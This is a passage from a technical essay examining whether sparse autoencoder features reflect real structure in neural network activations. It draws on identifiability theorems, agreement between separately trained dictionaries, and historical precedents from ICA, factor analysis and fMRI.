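Both descriptions are exact and use two atoms each, but they share no active atoms. A researcher who compared only the dictionaries would report perfect agreement.

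The usual way to exclude such cases is to require that a sparse code and the activation it produces have nearly the same length:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

where D is the dictionary and δ is small. Nobody can check this for every possible combination of atoms in a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for combinations that occur in practice, namely the atoms active in either of two observed activations. They also give a measure of how far a trained SAE departs from this condition. For two atoms of unit length it is the square of their overlap, so an overlap of 0.3 scores 0.09 and perpendicular atoms score zero. A standard TopK SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.183.

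They prove that if two SAEs meet this condition, reconstruct the data accurately and have sufficiently varied codes, their atoms and codes must be nearly the same. When they later checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean, they found that one assumption was too weak and replaced it. The theorem concerns only statistical identifiability, so it does not establish that the shared answer is true. Its conditions are also hard to meet. The measure is an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the worst case. For any given atom, the codes must also include pairs of activations that share only that atom. If "golden retriever" never appears without "dog", no such pair exists for "golden retriever".

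Nelson and colleagues then modified the TopK SAE in three steps. They allowed negative weights, added a penalty for departing from the isometry condition, and replaced the one-step encoder with one that repeatedly refines its code. The table shows the overlap between the atoms active in two runs, measured as the number active in both codes divided by the number active in either.

| Design | Artificial sparse mixtures | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
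|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| Negative weights allowed | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| Isometry penalty added | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| Multi-step encoder added | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

Each code on the real activations had 40 active atoms, so a score of 0.398 means that two runs shared about 23 of them, and 0.526 means that they shared about 28. The SAE with the penalty was more stable than TopK. On Pythia, however, the whole improvement came from allowing negative weights, and the penalty reversed part of it.

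The design in the bottom row is the most interesting for the sparse generative model. Its separately trained dictionaries agreed almost perfectly on true sparse mixtures, but on real activations they agreed less than plain TopK's did, even though the design had the lowest reconstruction error of the four. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training. Real activations may also not be sparse mixtures, and the contrast is some evidence for this, because the dictionaries did agree when the assumption was true. But the artificial data also had no noise, and its sources were equally common and almost unrelated to one another, so any of these differences might explain the result.

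### A theory that predicts agreement

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the most developed attempt to test the assumption through agreement. They ask which features separately trained SAEs should share if the sparse generative model is true.

They postulate that a model represents every text x exactly as f(x) = Az(x), where the columns of A are M atoms and the entries of z(x) are the sources. No source is negative, and at most K atoms are active in any text. The atoms must also be distinct enough that no combination of up to 2K of them nearly cancels, meaning that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every v with at most 2K nonzero entries.

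Hillar and Sommer's theorem compares the true dictionary with others of the same size and sparsity. Peng and colleagues prove a broader result that allows both to vary. If the true dictionary has M atoms with K active at a time, no exact dictionary can always use fewer than K atoms, and any exact dictionary with fewer than M atoms must use at least 2K for some texts. For example, if the true dictionary had 10,000 atoms with 20 active at a time, an exact dictionary with even one fewer atom would need at least 40 for some texts.

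The theorem requires every set of K atoms to occur together in some possible text, with strengths that vary freely. It does not cover the coloured shapes, because their strengths never varied. The requirement that every set occur is harder to believe, because it implies that some possible text activates "golden retriever" but not "dog".

A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers SAEs that have too few units for all the atoms and fit the data imperfectly. Suppose an SAE has m units, allows the correct number K of active units, meets the same condition on its atoms, and has an error within a constant factor of the best possible. Then it recovers the direction and activity of atom i, to any chosen accuracy, if

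pᵢ ≥ C · T(m).

Here pᵢ is the proportion of texts in which atom i is active, and T(m) is the sum of these proportions over all atoms outside the m most common. In addition, exactly K atoms must be active in each text, each atom must appear without any given other atom reasonably often, and the strengths of the active atoms must take all combinations of values between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, a small SAE should find the most common atoms, and a larger one should find the same atoms and some rarer ones.

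Another version covers families in which a child feature, such as "cat", appears only with its parent, "pet". It guarantees that some unit is active on the right texts for each feature, but not that the unit points in the right direction. If p and c are the strengths of "pet" and "cat", then for any positive λ,

p·pet + c·cat = (p + λc)·pet + c·(cat − λ·pet).

Both sides use two atoms and both are active on the same texts, so the data cannot determine the direction for "cat".

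The theorem leaves the size of C unspecified, but its proof contains a formula for it. With 32 active atoms, C is more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ even when every other quantity is as favourable as possible. Since no proportion can be greater than 1, the atoms missing from the dictionary would have to be so rare that no real collection of texts would contain one. A better proof might make C much smaller, but the guarantee would still be modest. Even if C were 1, and the frequency of atoms were inversely proportional to the square of their rank, the guarantee would cover only 64 true atoms in a dictionary of 4,096 units.

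Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak. In their simulations of sparse mixtures with eight active atoms, more than 90% of the features in small SAEs reappeared in every larger one when judged by their activity, far more than the guarantee requires. The theory therefore gives reason to expect common features to persist, but it does not predict what percentage will.

### Three predictions

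Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units on about 90 million of these vectors.

They predicted that many features in small SAEs would have matches in all larger ones. In SAEs with 4,096 units, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions matched a direction in each of the five larger SAEs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Comparing units by when they were active instead of by their directions gave 59.7% and 66.4%. The table gives more results for Gemini.

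| Units | Directions matched in a second run of the same size | Directions matched in every larger SAE | The same, with 128 active units in the smaller SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

As in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, a smaller share of features recurred across seeds in larger SAEs. But the number that recurred rose as SAE size increased, from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856. The theory can explain both trends, because a larger SAE can represent more of the common atoms and also uses some units for atoms too rare to recover reliably.

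If this explanation is right, common features should be the stable ones. Peng and colleagues found this in their larger SAEs. In Gemini SAEs with at least 16,384 units, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% of the time. The relationship seems much weaker in language models. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison between features that did and did not survive a change of seed. The surviving feature was more common 61% of the time in Pythia-70M and 49% of the time in GPT-2, where the result was no better than chance. The study excluded very rare features, and excluding them would have weakened the relationship. It also compared seeds instead of sizes. But the recovery principle should apply to both comparisons, so the weak relationship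 in language models is still a problem for the theory.

The second prediction was that SAEs trained on different texts would share the features common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 units on five mixtures of data sets, and between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across pairs. For principal components, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

Principal components are a poor baseline here because those with similar variances change direction very easily. If two components have variances of 1.01 and 1.00, a covariance of just 0.01 between them in another data set would turn both by 32 degrees. Eight of the ten pairs of mixtures have at least one data set in common, and 84% of the vectors in one random mixture are also in the mixture based on Wikipedia. Principal components rarely matched even between mixtures this similar, so they were easy for the SAEs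 to beat.

As SAEs grow, a general feature often splits into specific ones and disappears. The theory's third prediction was that the general feature would return alongside the specific ones in a large enough SAE. Peng and colleagues tested this on three hierarchies, looking for single units that identified the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the biological groups of species. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 units.

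The general feature for the letter "a" returns in a larger dictionary, as predicted. With 512 units, one unit responded to almost all of the tested words beginning with "a". With 2,048, the best unit for "a" still responded to every word beginning with "ah", but to only 24% of those beginning with "ab" and 34% of those beginning with "ap". With 131,072, it responded to over 90% of each. But the larger SAEs also had more active units, and the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the small SAEs 128 active units as well. The general feature had vanished mainly because the code was too sparse, rather than because of the dictionary's size.

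Average scores may also rise with size simply because a larger SAE has more units to choose from. For each category, the researchers chose the best unit on one set of examples and tested it on another. Single units in Korznikov's dictionaries with random atoms predicted labels nearly as well as those in trained SAEs. A baseline of random dictionaries of increasing size would show how much of the improvement comes from having more candidates.

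### What counts as a match

A cosine similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost never that close. Lim and colleagues confirmed this by randomly rotating one dictionary, which left no feature with a match. The matches must therefore come from something the two runs share.

The threshold is worse at distinguishing an atom from a mixture of atoms. If red and circle are perpendicular, the direction halfway between them has a similarity of 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 with each. At a threshold of 0.7, each of the six atoms in the dictionary of three colours and three shapes can therefore be matched with a different atom in the rival dictionary of nine combinations. Agreement is then 100%, although the two dictionaries share no atoms, and it falls to zero at a threshold of 0.8.

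Peng and colleagues explain splitting by proposing that small SAEs learn mixtures of atoms, which they call molecules. But a molecule made of equal parts "pet" and "cat" would count as a match for the pure "pet" atom in a larger SAE, so a match doesn't show that the small SAE learned the atom itself. Two directions at right angles to each other can also both match a third, so a feature with a match in every larger SAE need not be the same feature in all of them.

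Two stricter comparisons suggest that most matches are better than this. In a separate count, Peng and colleagues included only pairs in which neither direction had another partner above 0.7. This rule would eliminate the false agreement about coloured shapes, because red would match three combinations. Agreement between training mixtures hardly changed, at 25–57%. In Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues checked whether matched features were active on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched features and at most 0.03 for their second-best matches.

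The number of active units affects the percentage of shared features even more than the threshold does. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 units on the same Pythia-70M activations, changing only k, the number of active units. With k at 64, 64% of features reappeared in both of the other runs. With k at 128 it was 56%, and with k at 256 only 3%. Most units were almost never active with k at 256, but even among the rest only about 16% reappeared. The activations were identical in all three cases, so the percentage of shared features does not directly measure whether activations are sparse mixtures.

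The recovery principle assumes that k equals K, the true number of active atoms, but nobody knows K for a real model, so defenders of the theory could blame poor agreement on a wrong choice of k. The theory would be easier to refute if they had to choose k before measuring agreement, perhaps by a rule that had worked on artificial data.

### Rivals that also predict agreement

Peng and colleagues started all their simulations from sparse mixtures. They trained no SAEs on Gaussian data, shuffled data or the activations of an untrained model, so their experiments do not show how much agreement to expect if the sparse generative model is false. We can work out roughly what would happen under some alternatives to that model.

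If the vectors were Gaussian noise with the same correlations as the real ones, separately trained dictionaries should agree on little. Reversing the sign of any principal component would leave the distribution of the data unchanged. A direction that combined 50 components would therefore have 2⁵⁰ equally good versions, differing only in the signs of those components, and nothing would lead separate runs to the same one. Only directions close to a few principal components could reappear reliably. Agreement on thousands of features is good evidence against this kind of noise, though training SAEs on such data would be a more convincing test.

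A smooth curve is a more serious alternative explanation for the agreement. In the earlier example, an SAE covers a circle with 20 evenly spaced atoms whose positions are arbitrary. Two runs might place their atoms differently, but every atom in one would be within 9 degrees of an atom in the other, a similarity of at least 0.988. An SAE with 40 atoms on the circle would match as well, so all of these arbitrary atoms would pass the persistence test. The stricter count would detect this, since each atom has about five partners within 46 degrees, so curves like this cannot explain most of the agreement between training mixtures.

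Clusters could explain the agreement between dictionaries. If texts on the same topic formed a tight group, far from other groups, an SAE might give each group its own atom. It could then find the same atoms with any seed, at any sufficient size and in any training data that covered the topic. Peng and colleagues compare SAEs with k-means, a standard method for finding clusters, but only on how common their features are. They do not report how often cluster centres match across training mixtures, which would be a better baseline than principal components.

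Statisticians have studied a similar problem in judging whether clusters are real. The survey *Clustering Stability* (2010) explains that an ideal clustering algorithm is stable if its objective has a single best solution and unstable if it has several. Neither stability nor instability shows whether the data contain clusters. If points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and k-means is run with three clusters, the best solution always cuts the line at ⅓ and ⅔, although the data have no clusters. If the data instead form three clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle and k-means is run with two, there are three equally good ways to merge a pair, so separate runs can disagree even though the clusters are obvious.

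### When agreement is evidence

The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He was defending the use of several simplified models of the same population, hoping that a result common to all of them would not depend on any one simplification. The philosopher William Wimsatt developed this idea in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), arguing that we have good reason to believe in something when we can detect it by several independent methods, ones that would fail for different reasons.

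Suppose five methods each have a 20% chance of reporting a particular false feature. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five report it is about 0.03%. If all five make the error for the same reason, the chance is still 20%, and agreement from the other four methods provides no further evidence that the feature is real.

Wimsatt's own example of false robustness comes from evolutionary biology. Many mathematical models seemed to show that natural selection between groups could hardly ever be important. Michael Wade then found that the models shared simplifying assumptions unfavourable to group selection, which explained their agreement. In his experiments with flour beetles, group selection had large effects.

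Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued in a 1993 reply to Levins that if we know at least one of a set of models is true, anything they all imply must also be true. If they may all be false, their agreement might reflect only what they have in common. SAEs that differ only in their seed are an extreme case, because they all describe activations as sparse sums of fixed directions and would all be wrong if that description were wrong.

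In simulations by Wang and colleagues, separate runs of a standard SAE seem to have made some of the same errors. The atoms from one run had an average similarity of 0.48 with the true atoms, but 0.57 with those from another run. If the errors had been unrelated, the runs should generally have resembled each other less than they resembled the truth, because a comparison between runs includes the errors of both. The variant that learns features in a fixed order came much closer to this pattern. Its similarity was 0.81 with the true atoms and 0.66 between runs, almost exactly the 0.81² expected from unrelated errors. The calculation is rough, because it uses averages and the matching procedure favours similar pairs, but it shows that runs can be less accurate than their agreement suggests.

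Separately trained dictionaries sometimes even share a random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection. They suspect that this helped another team match features between neighbouring layers.

Peng and colleagues' evidence is stronger by Wimsatt's standard than a comparison of seeds, because they also changed the size of the SAE, the training texts and the embedding model. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features in the largest Gemini SAE matched a feature in the largest Nemotron SAE, with a correlation of at least 0.7 between their activity on the same texts. A looser threshold of 0.5 gave about 27,000 matches, including a feature for trade tariffs. Because they appear in both models, these features are unlikely to be accidents of one model's training, but they may still come from the texts, which were the same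 for both. Every SAE was also a TopK SAE with the same kind of encoder, so the evidence would be stronger if a method with different assumptions, such as clustering, found the same features.

### What disagreement would refute

Disagreement between dictionaries does refute the claim that one SAE lists all of a model's features. If a second run finds recognisable features that the first did not, the first list was incomplete.

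Two dictionaries can share few features even if every feature is real. Suppose a layer has a million equally common atoms, and each SAE perfectly recovers a random 131,000 of them. Two runs would share only about 13% of their features. Paulo and Belrose's 30% overlap is compatible with all the unshared features being real, and also with most of them being artefacts.

Separately trained dictionaries can also differ in their individual atoms but span much the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues found this for the features that rarely recurred across runs. They reproduced it with artificial data in which some of the true atoms lay in a subspace of only a few dimensions. The SAEs recovered that subspace but not the atoms, so the runs produced different atoms even though the data came from a sparse generative model.

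Suppose instead that two SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, met Nelson and colleagues' isometry condition and still had different atoms. Their theorem would then imply that the codes were not varied enough to determine the atoms. This would refute the claim that the activations determine one true set of atoms, which researchers need in order to call the recovered features the network's own. It would not refute x = Az, because both dictionaries would be accurate sparse descriptions of the same activations.

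Current SAEs are not accurate enough for this test. On Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues' SAEs had squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18 on activations scaled to unit length, and the theorem guarantees close agreement only as the error approaches zero.

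## What standards from outside the decomposition can show

Two dictionaries can agree and both be wrong, so a more convincing check is to compare a recovered component with something known by other means, such as the original recording of a voice or the length of a box. Researchers made such comparisons for ICA and factor analysis long before SAEs existed. In one brain-imaging case, ICA did well by an outside standard, but specialists still disagreed about which assumption explained its success.

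### Voices mixed on purpose

In *A Non-linear Information Maximisation Algorithm that Performs Blind Separation*, Bell and Sejnowski took three-second extracts from five separate recordings of three people speaking. They used a matrix A of random numbers to combine the extracts on a computer into five mixtures, each of which sounded like babble. Their ICA algorithm, Infomax, then learned a matrix W to unmix them.

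They had chosen A themselves, so they could inspect the product WA. If the unmixing is perfect, each row and column of WA has only one nonzero entry, so every output carries a single voice. On average, about 95% of each output came from one recording, and the rest was inaudible. The algorithm also succeeded in all their other tests, with up to ten sources.

This outside standard is very clear, but the experimenters had also made ICA's assumptions true. The recordings were unrelated, and the computer mixed them in the same proportions at every instant. Bell and Sejnowski point out that microphones in a room would not pick up such simple mixtures. Sound takes about 3 milliseconds to travel an extra metre, or 23 samples at their recording rate, so a voice reaches each microphone at a different time. A fixed matrix cannot describe that kind of mixing. The experiment therefore shows that Infomax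 works when ICA's assumptions are true, but it doesn't show whether they are true of recordings made in a room.

Tests of SAEs on artificial activations have the same limitation, and they can also be too easy. Korznikov and colleagues note that earlier tests typically used about two atoms per dimension, while SAEs trained on real networks often have 32 to 256 units per dimension. Even at 32 atoms per dimension, the difficulty depends on how many atoms are active at once. Chen and colleagues report that their algorithm recovered nearly all of 4,096 atoms in 128 dimensions, but with only three active at a time. Most SAE designs failed on Korznikov and colleagues' data, which had 20 active at a time.

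### Boxes with known dimensions

Psychologists use factor analysis to explain the correlations among many measurements, such as test scores, with a few hidden factors. It has the same ambiguity as x = Az, because rotating the factors doesn't change how well they fit. L. L. Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation with the simplest structure, in which each measurement depends on only some of the factors. This is also a sparsity assumption, but it concerns the entries of A instead of the sources.

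The true factors behind a set of test scores are unknown, so Thurstone tested factor analysis on boxes, whose dimensions were known. He calculated 26 quantities from the three dimensions of thirty boxes, including areas, ratios, diagonals and volume. He then extracted three factors, rotated them by hand, and recovered the expected structure. Browne (2001), in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, calls the boxes hypothetical, but R Documentation's *R matrix for Thurstone's 26 hypothetical box attributes* quotes Thurstone as saying that his laboratory measured them. *Evaluation of factor analytic research procedures by means of simulated correlation matrices* mentions similar demonstrations with balls and cups of coffee.

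Thurstone knew the answer, however, and could have used it while rotating by hand. Browne explains that hand rotation could take weeks, and that an analyst's background knowledge could guide every turn. Two standard computer methods, varimax and direct quartimin, fail on the same data because most of the 26 quantities depend on more than one dimension. Thurstone showed that one of the possible rotations matched the boxes, but not that someone who didn't know the data came from boxes would have chosen it.

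Jennrich and Trendafilov (2005), in *Independent component analysis as a rotation method*, later recovered the dimensions of each box accurately by rotating the components to make them as independent as possible, instead of making the structure simple. But Thurstone himself observed that tall boxes tend to be wide and thick as well, so this result doesn't show that the dimensions of boxes are independent. Varimax can also reveal the dimensions after a suitable rescaling of the measurements, according to R Documentation. Methods with different assumptions can therefore pass the same test, so passing it doesn't establish any one of the assumptions.

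### Tom Swift's metal boxes

Armstrong's *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis* (1967) uses boxes to make the opposite point. Its fictional analyst, Tom Swift, receives 63 metal boxes and knows nothing about geometry or metals. He takes 11 measurements of each box, all of which depend on only five quantities: length, width, thickness, density and cost per pound. He runs a common form of factor analysis and finds three factors, which he names compactness, intensity and shortness. These factors account for 90.7% of the variance but are not the five quantities.

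Swift could easily have drawn false conclusions from this success. A cube with sides of 2 and a slab measuring 3 × 3 × ½ both have a surface area of 24, but their volumes are 8 and 4.5. In Swift's data, however, surface area and volume had a correlation of 0.969, so he might have decided that they measured the same thing. When he added nine more measurements, such as hardness and melting point, he found five factors and called them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length.

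The joke names illustrate a serious point about labels given after the analysis. In *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis*, Armstrong and Soelberg (1968) gave another example, in which the factors seemed meaningful but a reliability check would have shown they were worthless. Two thirds of the 46 recent papers they surveyed reported no such check.

Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, blamed Swift's choices rather than factor analysis. Swift had used principal components, kept too few of them, and required them to be uncorrelated. The boxes' dimensions were correlated, however, because Armstrong never let the width be less than the thickness, or the length less than the width, so a thick box also had to be wide and long. In a simulation of 10,000 such boxes, thickness and width had a correlation of 0.60.

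Armstrong's data were no longer available, so Preacher and MacCallum used correlations that another researcher had generated in the same way. They compared the data with random data to decide how many factors to keep, and allowed the factors to be correlated. This gave four clear factors: thickness, width, length, and one that combined density with cost per pound. More careful analysis of the same measurements might not have separated density from cost per pound, because only one measurement depended on cost per pound and the two quantities seem to have varied together across the nine metals.

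The repair is convincing for the boxes because their known dimensions confirm it. Preacher and MacCallum then applied both approaches to 24 mental ability tests taken by 145 schoolchildren, which had no known dimensions. They preferred their own solution because its structure was simpler and because it resembled earlier factor analyses of the same tests. Those may be good reasons, but the rotation was designed to produce a simple structure, and the earlier analyses shared many of its assumptions. Success on the boxes can show that a method is able to find the true dimensions, but it cannot replace an outside standard for the tests.

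### The brain-imaging dispute

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow in small blocks of the brain called voxels. Analysts often treat each scan as a sum of maps of brain activity whose strengths change over time. They can use independent component analysis (ICA) to search for maps that are statistically independent across voxels, although there is no physical reason for the maps to be independent.

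*Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* (Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues, 2009) tested ICA on scans of people looking at pictures in eight categories, such as faces and houses. An earlier analysis using the known timing of the pictures had identified the category from the pattern of activity with 96% accuracy. Using maps from two ICA algorithms, FastICA and Infomax, gave 82% and 89% accuracy. When the team excluded the voxels that responded most strongly to either of the two categories being compared, accuracy was still 73% and 80%, compared with 94% for the earlier method.

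The maps evidently contained detailed information about what people had seen, even though independence was, in the team's words, "surely violated" because the categories activated heavily overlapping parts of the same region.

But on the original scans, ICA found only one map that followed the task, and that map didn't distinguish faces from shoes. The team therefore cut up the scans and joined together the periods in which people saw the same category. They then used ICA to find the response to the pictures within a series that contained, for example, only faces. Separate training and test scans made the comparison of maps fair, but the categories had been separated using the labels, not ICA.

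To find out why ICA worked, the team simulated two maps on a grid of 100 by 100 points, each with a rectangular active area and a background of lower values. The rectangles covered 15% and 20% of the grid. If they overlap at 300 points, the second covers 20% of the first, just as it covers 20% of the whole grid. The maps are then independent, because knowing that a point is active in one gives no information about whether it is active in the other. Sliding the rectangles apart makes the maps dependent.

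In one version of this experiment, both algorithms failed on the independent maps and succeeded on the separated ones. With smaller rectangles, covering 4% and 5% of the grid, both algorithms succeeded at every degree of overlap. Daubechies and colleagues concluded that the algorithms worked because the maps were sparse, and that independence mattered much less.

Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, objected that changing the size of a rectangle also changes the distribution of values in the map. For the medium and large rectangles, the excess kurtosis was close to zero, as it is for a Gaussian. The distribution also had two peaks, while the algorithms assumed a single sharp peak with heavy tails.

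The rebuilt simulation used sources that were always independent and varied only their distribution. The table gives the average error, where 0 is perfect and anything below 0.1 is good. One version of Infomax was designed for heavy-tailed sources and another for flatter ones, and the flexible algorithm could adapt to either.

| Active area | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | Infomax, heavy-tailed | Infomax, flatter | FastICA | Flexible algorithm |
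|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Calhoun and colleagues emphasise the bottom row, where the usual algorithms did best although most of the map was active. This is weaker evidence against the sparsity explanation than it seems, because when nearly every point is active, the few background points stand out, and the map is sparse if measured from its typical value instead of from the background. They acknowledge that sparsity depends on this choice. The row for large rectangles is better evidence against the explanation. About half of each map was active, so it was not sparse by either measure, yet two of the algorithms separated the sources almost perfectly.

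### Each side was partly right

Near-Gaussian sources explain why the algorithms failed on independent maps, but not why the same algorithms succeeded when Daubechies and colleagues slid the rectangles apart. Sliding them didn't change the distribution of each map.

In another example from Daubechies and colleagues, each data point lies mostly along one of two directions, chosen at random, and its strength along that direction is Gaussian. Infomax and FastICA both found the two directions. Since ICA cannot separate Gaussian sources, Daubechies and colleagues took this as further evidence for sparsity. Calhoun and colleagues replied that the sources were not Gaussian. Each source's spread is ten times as large in some points as in the rest. If the two directions are equally common, this gives an excess kurtosis of about 2.9, almost as high as for a Laplace distribution.

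They were right about the shape, but the sources are not independent either, because one is narrow whenever the other is wide. If both have a variance of 1, the average of s₁²s₂² is about 0.04, whereas independence would make it 1. This dependence helps the algorithms. Halfway between the two sources, the data are exactly Gaussian, so the excess kurtosis falls from 2.9 to zero. With independent sources of the same shape, it would fall only to 1.4. An algorithm that looks for heavy tails can therefore find these directions more easily than it could if the sources were independent, as it assumes. A similar effect may explain its success with the separated rectangles.

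Daubechies and colleagues also ran a new experiment on three people, who watched two flashing wedges that each covered a third of a disc. The team varied how much the wedges overlapped. Scans with one wedge at a time showed which voxels each wedge activated, which gave the team a better outside standard for checking ICA's maps. Making the wedges independent improved the maps slightly at best. Including more of the brain in the analysis, so that the active voxels were a smaller share of the total, usually improved them more.

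The team credited sparsity again, but Calhoun's objection applies here too. An idealised map that is simply on in a proportion p of voxels and off in the rest has an excess kurtosis of

[1 − 6p(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)].

The excess kurtosis of a map whose voxels are either on or off is −1.5 if a third of them are on and about 15 if a twentieth are. Including more of the brain therefore made the maps both sparser and more heavy-tailed, so the experiment could not separate sparsity from heavy tails as explanations. Calhoun and colleagues did not reanalyse these scans, although they cite other work in which more flexible ICA algorithms did well on fMRI.

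Both sides could accept that ICA's maps contained real information about the brain. But the accuracy figures did not show whether independence, sparsity or heavy tails was responsible, or whether any of these was strictly true of the brain. To investigate that, researchers had to change one property while holding the others fixed, which is much easier in a simulation. A similar problem had already arisen when ICA found edges in photographs.

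### Labelled concepts and linear probes

For language models, the most common outside standard is a set of texts that people have labelled, for example by language or topic. If one SAE unit is active on nearly all the French texts and hardly any others, that is evidence it tracks French. The labels came from people who never saw the SAE, so this is better evidence than a description written after looking at what activates the unit.

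Researchers often compare SAE units with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. It predicts "French" when

w · x + b > 0,

where training chooses the direction w and the threshold b. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a 2025 finding by Kantamneni and colleagues that SAEs do worse than such probes. This matters to anyone who wants to detect a known concept, but it is weak evidence against the sparse generative model. SAEs also did worse than probes on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, where the model was true by construction. A probe learns from the labels, while an SAE has to find the concept without them.

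A probe's success is equally weak evidence for the model. Linear probes show that information is available in a simple form, but any weighted sum of sources is too. In Armstrong's boxes, for example, the total edge length is 4 × (length + width + thickness). A linear probe given the three dimensions could calculate it perfectly, although it is not a fourth dimension. A probe could also read the sign of one coordinate from purely Gaussian data.

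The direction of a good probe also doesn't have to match an atom. Suppose two atoms point along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). To measure the first source without interference from the second, a probe should be perpendicular to the second atom. It should therefore point along (0.8, −0.6), which is 37 degrees from the first atom. Similarly, an SAE's atom for French and a probe for French could point in rather different directions and both be correct.

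Labelled tests measure something that reconstruction misses. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite their poor reconstructions. On language models, they also reconstruct poorly but score well on the labelled tasks in SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE tests. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that SAEBench scores vary a good deal between runs, which makes small differences between SAEs hard to interpret.

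*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a way to test benchmarks. It uses 35 SAEs trained on the same artificial data, which has 16,384 known features. Each SAE has 4,096 units, and the set covers five designs at seven levels of sparsity. The test also includes deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect one, whose units have exactly the right directions and activity for the first 4,096 features. A good benchmark should rank the perfect SAE first and the damaged ones last.

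One of the damaged SAEs has its atoms shuffled among its units but keeps the original encoder, so every unit is active on the same inputs as before. Any test based only on when units are active must therefore give it the same score as the original SAE. A good result on labelled texts can support the claim that a unit tracks French, but it cannot show that the unit's atom is the direction the network uses for French.

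The perfect SAE also shows why a missing concept is hard to interpret. It has no units for the other 12,288 features, so it could do badly on a label that depends on one of them. The cause would be the size of the dictionary, since every unit it has is correct.

### What interventions add

Changing an activation and observing the model's output provides another outside standard, because fitting an SAE involves no such changes. If strengthening an atom labelled "French" makes the model write in French, this is evidence that later parts of the network respond to the atom's direction. Labelled texts cannot provide that evidence.

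But many directions have effects, including mixtures of atoms. For a small change, the effect of adding an amount α of direction d is roughly

α(g · d),

where g records how sensitive the output is to each coordinate of the activation. Suppose the atoms for French and for formality are perpendicular, and strengthening either by one unit raises the model's score for the word "vous" by 1. A direction halfway between them raises the score by about 1.41. A researcher who ranked directions by the size of their effect would therefore prefer the mixture to either atom.

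A researcher could expose the mistake by testing a more specific prediction. Strengthening the true atom for French should make the output French without making it more formal, while strengthening the mixture should do both. The researcher also needs to try other directions, since dictionaries with atoms confined near random starting points did about as well as trained SAEs on Korznikov's editing test.

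Even a specific effect may not identify a particular atom. The experiments by Engels, Michaud and colleagues on days and months are good evidence that models use the planes containing those circles, but a plane contains infinitely many possible sets of atoms.

### Known causes and unknown representations

Training a network on data with known causes does not necessarily avoid the circularity. The tiny networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* formed their activations by multiplying the features by a matrix, so every activation was a linear mixture by design. The experiments tested whether training would lead to superposition, but they did not test whether larger networks mix features linearly.

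In a network with more freedom, the causes of the data may not be the sources of its activations. Suppose researchers train a network to predict the weight of a metal box from its length, width, thickness and density. The network could store these four quantities separately, combine the first three into volume, or store the logarithms of all four, which would turn the multiplication into addition. The data would have the same four causes in each case, so an SAE that returned an atom for volume would fail a comparison with them, but it might still describe the network correctly.

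The researchers could test whether the network uses volume by intervening on that atom. If the network does, strengthening the atom to represent double the volume should double the predicted weight of both an aluminium box and a gold one. They could also compare boxes with different shapes but the same volume, which should activate the atom equally. Knowing the causes makes these experiments easier to design, but the researchers still have to discover which quantities the network represents.

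### When the choice of labels brings back the circle

Suppose a team lists 100 concepts before training an SAE with 65,536 units, then finds that 80 of the concepts are each tracked well by a different unit. If interventions on those units also have the predicted effects, the team has good evidence for those 80 features, but it has no outside evidence about the other 65,456 units. It also can't conclude that 80% of the others are real, because people choose concepts that they can name and find in texts, and these may be the ones that an SAE represents best. An unlabelled unit might be an artefact, or it might be like the counter in Smith's example, which performs a definite function but has no recognisable meaning.

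The team could at least measure how much of the variance in the activations the 80 features account for. If they accounted for only 5%, the claim that all activity is a sparse mixture would still depend on the other 95%. Even if they accounted for much more, the remainder could be dense or curved. Tests of individual features can support the claim that a network represents many concepts as directions, but they can't show that its activations contain nothing else.

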